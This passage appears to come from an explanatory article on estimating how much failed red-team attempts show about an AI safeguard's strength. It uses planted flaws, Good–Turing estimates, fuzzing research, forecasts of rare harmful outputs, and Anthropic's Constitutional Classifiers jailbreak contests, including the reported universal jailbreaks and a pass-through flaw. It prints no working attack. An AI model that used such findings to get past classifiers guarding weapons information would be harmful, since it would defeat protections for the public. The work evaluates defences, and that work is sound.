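If attackers find all ten planted flaws, the 95% lower limit on their power is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. They would have to find all of about 30 to raise it to 90%. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw exists, and the crowd would find such a flaw 90% of the time. If the crowd finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

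(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%.

With a power of only 20%, it would fall to 44%, so the contest would have provided almost no reassurance.

The calculation applies only to flaws that are as hard to find as the planted ones. Designers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of, which are probably easier to find than the ones they overlooked. Planted flaws can also distract attackers from real ones, especially if finding a planted flaw earns a prize. Organisers can limit this distraction by putting the planted flaws in a separate copy of the guarded lane and randomly assigning some attackers to it.

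### The chance that the next break is new

When a contest produces some breaks, the analyst can ask whether the next one is likely to reveal a new attack family. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised a simple estimate during their wartime codebreaking work:

chance that the next break belongs to a new family = families seen exactly once ÷ total breaks.

If 16 of 200 breaks are in families seen only once, the estimate is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. If we removed each break from the log in turn, those 16 would be the ones whose family doesn't appear among the other 199, so each would have been new. The estimate is imprecise with so few rare families. If another eight families appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 13%.

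The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next break belongs to a new family requires far fewer assumptions than an estimate of the total number of families. A hundred families that almost nobody could find would add 100 to the total but hardly change that chance. A low Good–Turing estimate therefore doesn't show that few families remain. For both estimates, the analyst should count each person only once per family.

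With no breaks, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem in software testing by counting the different paths that inputs take through a program's code, which are more common than security flaws. Testers often generate these inputs with a fuzzer, a program that sends huge numbers of them to another program and watches for crashes.

In one example, a fuzzer had sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library after 12 hours without causing a crash. It had reached 447 paths exactly once each, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. A crash would also count as a new path, so the estimated chance of a crash was no higher. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

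If the inputs were independent, the rule of three gives a much lower limit for the first 12 hours, about 0.05 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is still useful because it shows whether the search is reaching unfamiliar parts of the program, where past failures are a poor guide. A contest's organisers could similarly count the different ways the guarded system responds, such as which filters react. An estimate based on those counts would be an upper limit on the chance of a break only if every break had to involve a new kind of response. It would also cover only what this particular search could produce, as Böhme points out for fuzzers.

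Good–Turing assumes that the next attempt comes from the same mix as earlier ones, but attackers learn. In one of Böhme's forecasts, ten minutes of testing had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer, which builds on its earlier successes. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such adaptive searches. A tester who relied on them might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Contestants adapt at least as much as the fuzzer, so the 8% is probably too low if they are still learning.

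Counting ideas instead of attempts causes the opposite error. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which the 100th input reaches a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing figure rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such element, which gives 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Contest attacks often combine several ideas, so analysts should likewise count the attempts that contain a rare idea, not the ideas.

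### Forecasting from failed attempts

A safeguard that survives a contest may face far more attempts after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably reveal no failures, but ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred. If the test found none, the rule of three would allow for up to 30,000 failures in those ten billion prompts, which is correct but too loose a bound to help much.

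In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failed attempts by measuring how close each came to success. A prompt that works once in a thousand tries and one that works once in a billion will usually both fail if each is tried only once. Running each prompt many times, or calculating the probability of a harmful response from the model's output probabilities, can distinguish them.

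They assume that the highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the chance of success that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. In an invented example, Q is 0.01% for the best prompt in a hundred and 0.1% for the best in a thousand. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is then

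best in 10,000: −ln Q = 6.91 × 0.75 = 5.18, so Q = 0.6%

best in 100,000: −ln Q = 5.18 × 0.75 = 3.89, so Q = 2.1%.

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores. When they used 900 prompts seeking dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

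A factor of ten is a wide margin, and even this accuracy depends on two assumptions that Schwarzer and Niekum describe. The tail must keep following the line, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will do worst after release. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. They propose training models to make the forecasts accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

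In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure rare harmful responses with fewer samples. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful responses more often, then adjust for how likely the original model was to write each response. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An attack that almost never works as written may therefore work regularly after a small edit.

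Contest organisers could rerun the guarded lane's failed attacks in this way to see whether any came close. But Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt and who draw from the same mix of prompts before and after release. A forecast from contest attempts would cover more attempts of the same kind but miss new ideas for attacks, which are the main reason to fear that a safeguard will eventually fail.

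### Anthropic's two contests

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' messages and Claude's answers, show how quickly a null result can change. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of the people they invited to the first programme were active. Participants spent two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained one, even though an answer counted if it had half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's.

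How impressive this result is depends on what counts as a break. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard, and four contained an answer to even the most resistant question. So although no break was universal, attackers got answers to every question. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the choice of target, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still show a worrying gap. The researchers reply, in effect, that many high scores came from weaknesses in the grading, and that the answers were less useful than their scores implied.

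The programme also had an accidental error that worked like a planted flaw. The deployment let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and one report that seemed to describe a universal jailbreak had succeeded because of this. The crowd could therefore find or stumble on at least one real gap, but one example is little evidence of how well it could find others.

Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline universal jailbreak.

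| | First programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over a week |
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Apparently the updated version, with far fewer refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
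| Feedback | Limited, usually with one chance to resubmit | Automatic grading |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Too much changed between the two contests to tell why only the second produced a universal jailbreak, and chance alone could explain it. None of the 183 participants in the first contest found one, but by the rule of three, up to 1.6% of people like them could have been capable of it. In the second contest, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found one. At that rate, there was a 58% chance that none of the first 183 would succeed. The 339 may exclude people who never passed the first level, in which case the second contest's true success rate was lower.

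The five days before anyone cleared every level better illustrate the risk of relying on attempt counts. If the 300,000 chats were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 took place in those five days. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of one success per 71,000 chats, or about 1.2 successes in the remaining 86,000, but there were four. Participants had been learning all week, and on the third day Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

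Participants also had to pass eight levels, which takes time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that how much early failures reveal about the risk of completion depends on whether attackers keep their progress. In their example of a four-stage task, ten failures at each stage are enough to certify a low risk of completion for 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but for only ten attempts if the attacker keeps each completed stage.

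The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. A criminal would have no automatic grader to confirm that an answer was correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

### The tests of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the attempts are independent, one break in 198,000 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 42,000 on the success rate per attempt. If 40 people had made all the attempts, the upper limit on the share of such people who could find a universal jailbreak would be about 7%.

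The absence of a universal jailbreak also does not show that the new system is stronger than the old one. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would find none in 1,700 hours 63% of the time. Anthropic's comparison of components, in which a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation cut successful attempts by more than half, is better evidence.

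In the newest comparable programme, Anthropic's 2026 series of bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers, an automated attacker later outdid the volunteers. The volunteers' failures were evidence of what similar people could do with similar effort, but they did not show how much a stronger attacker could find.
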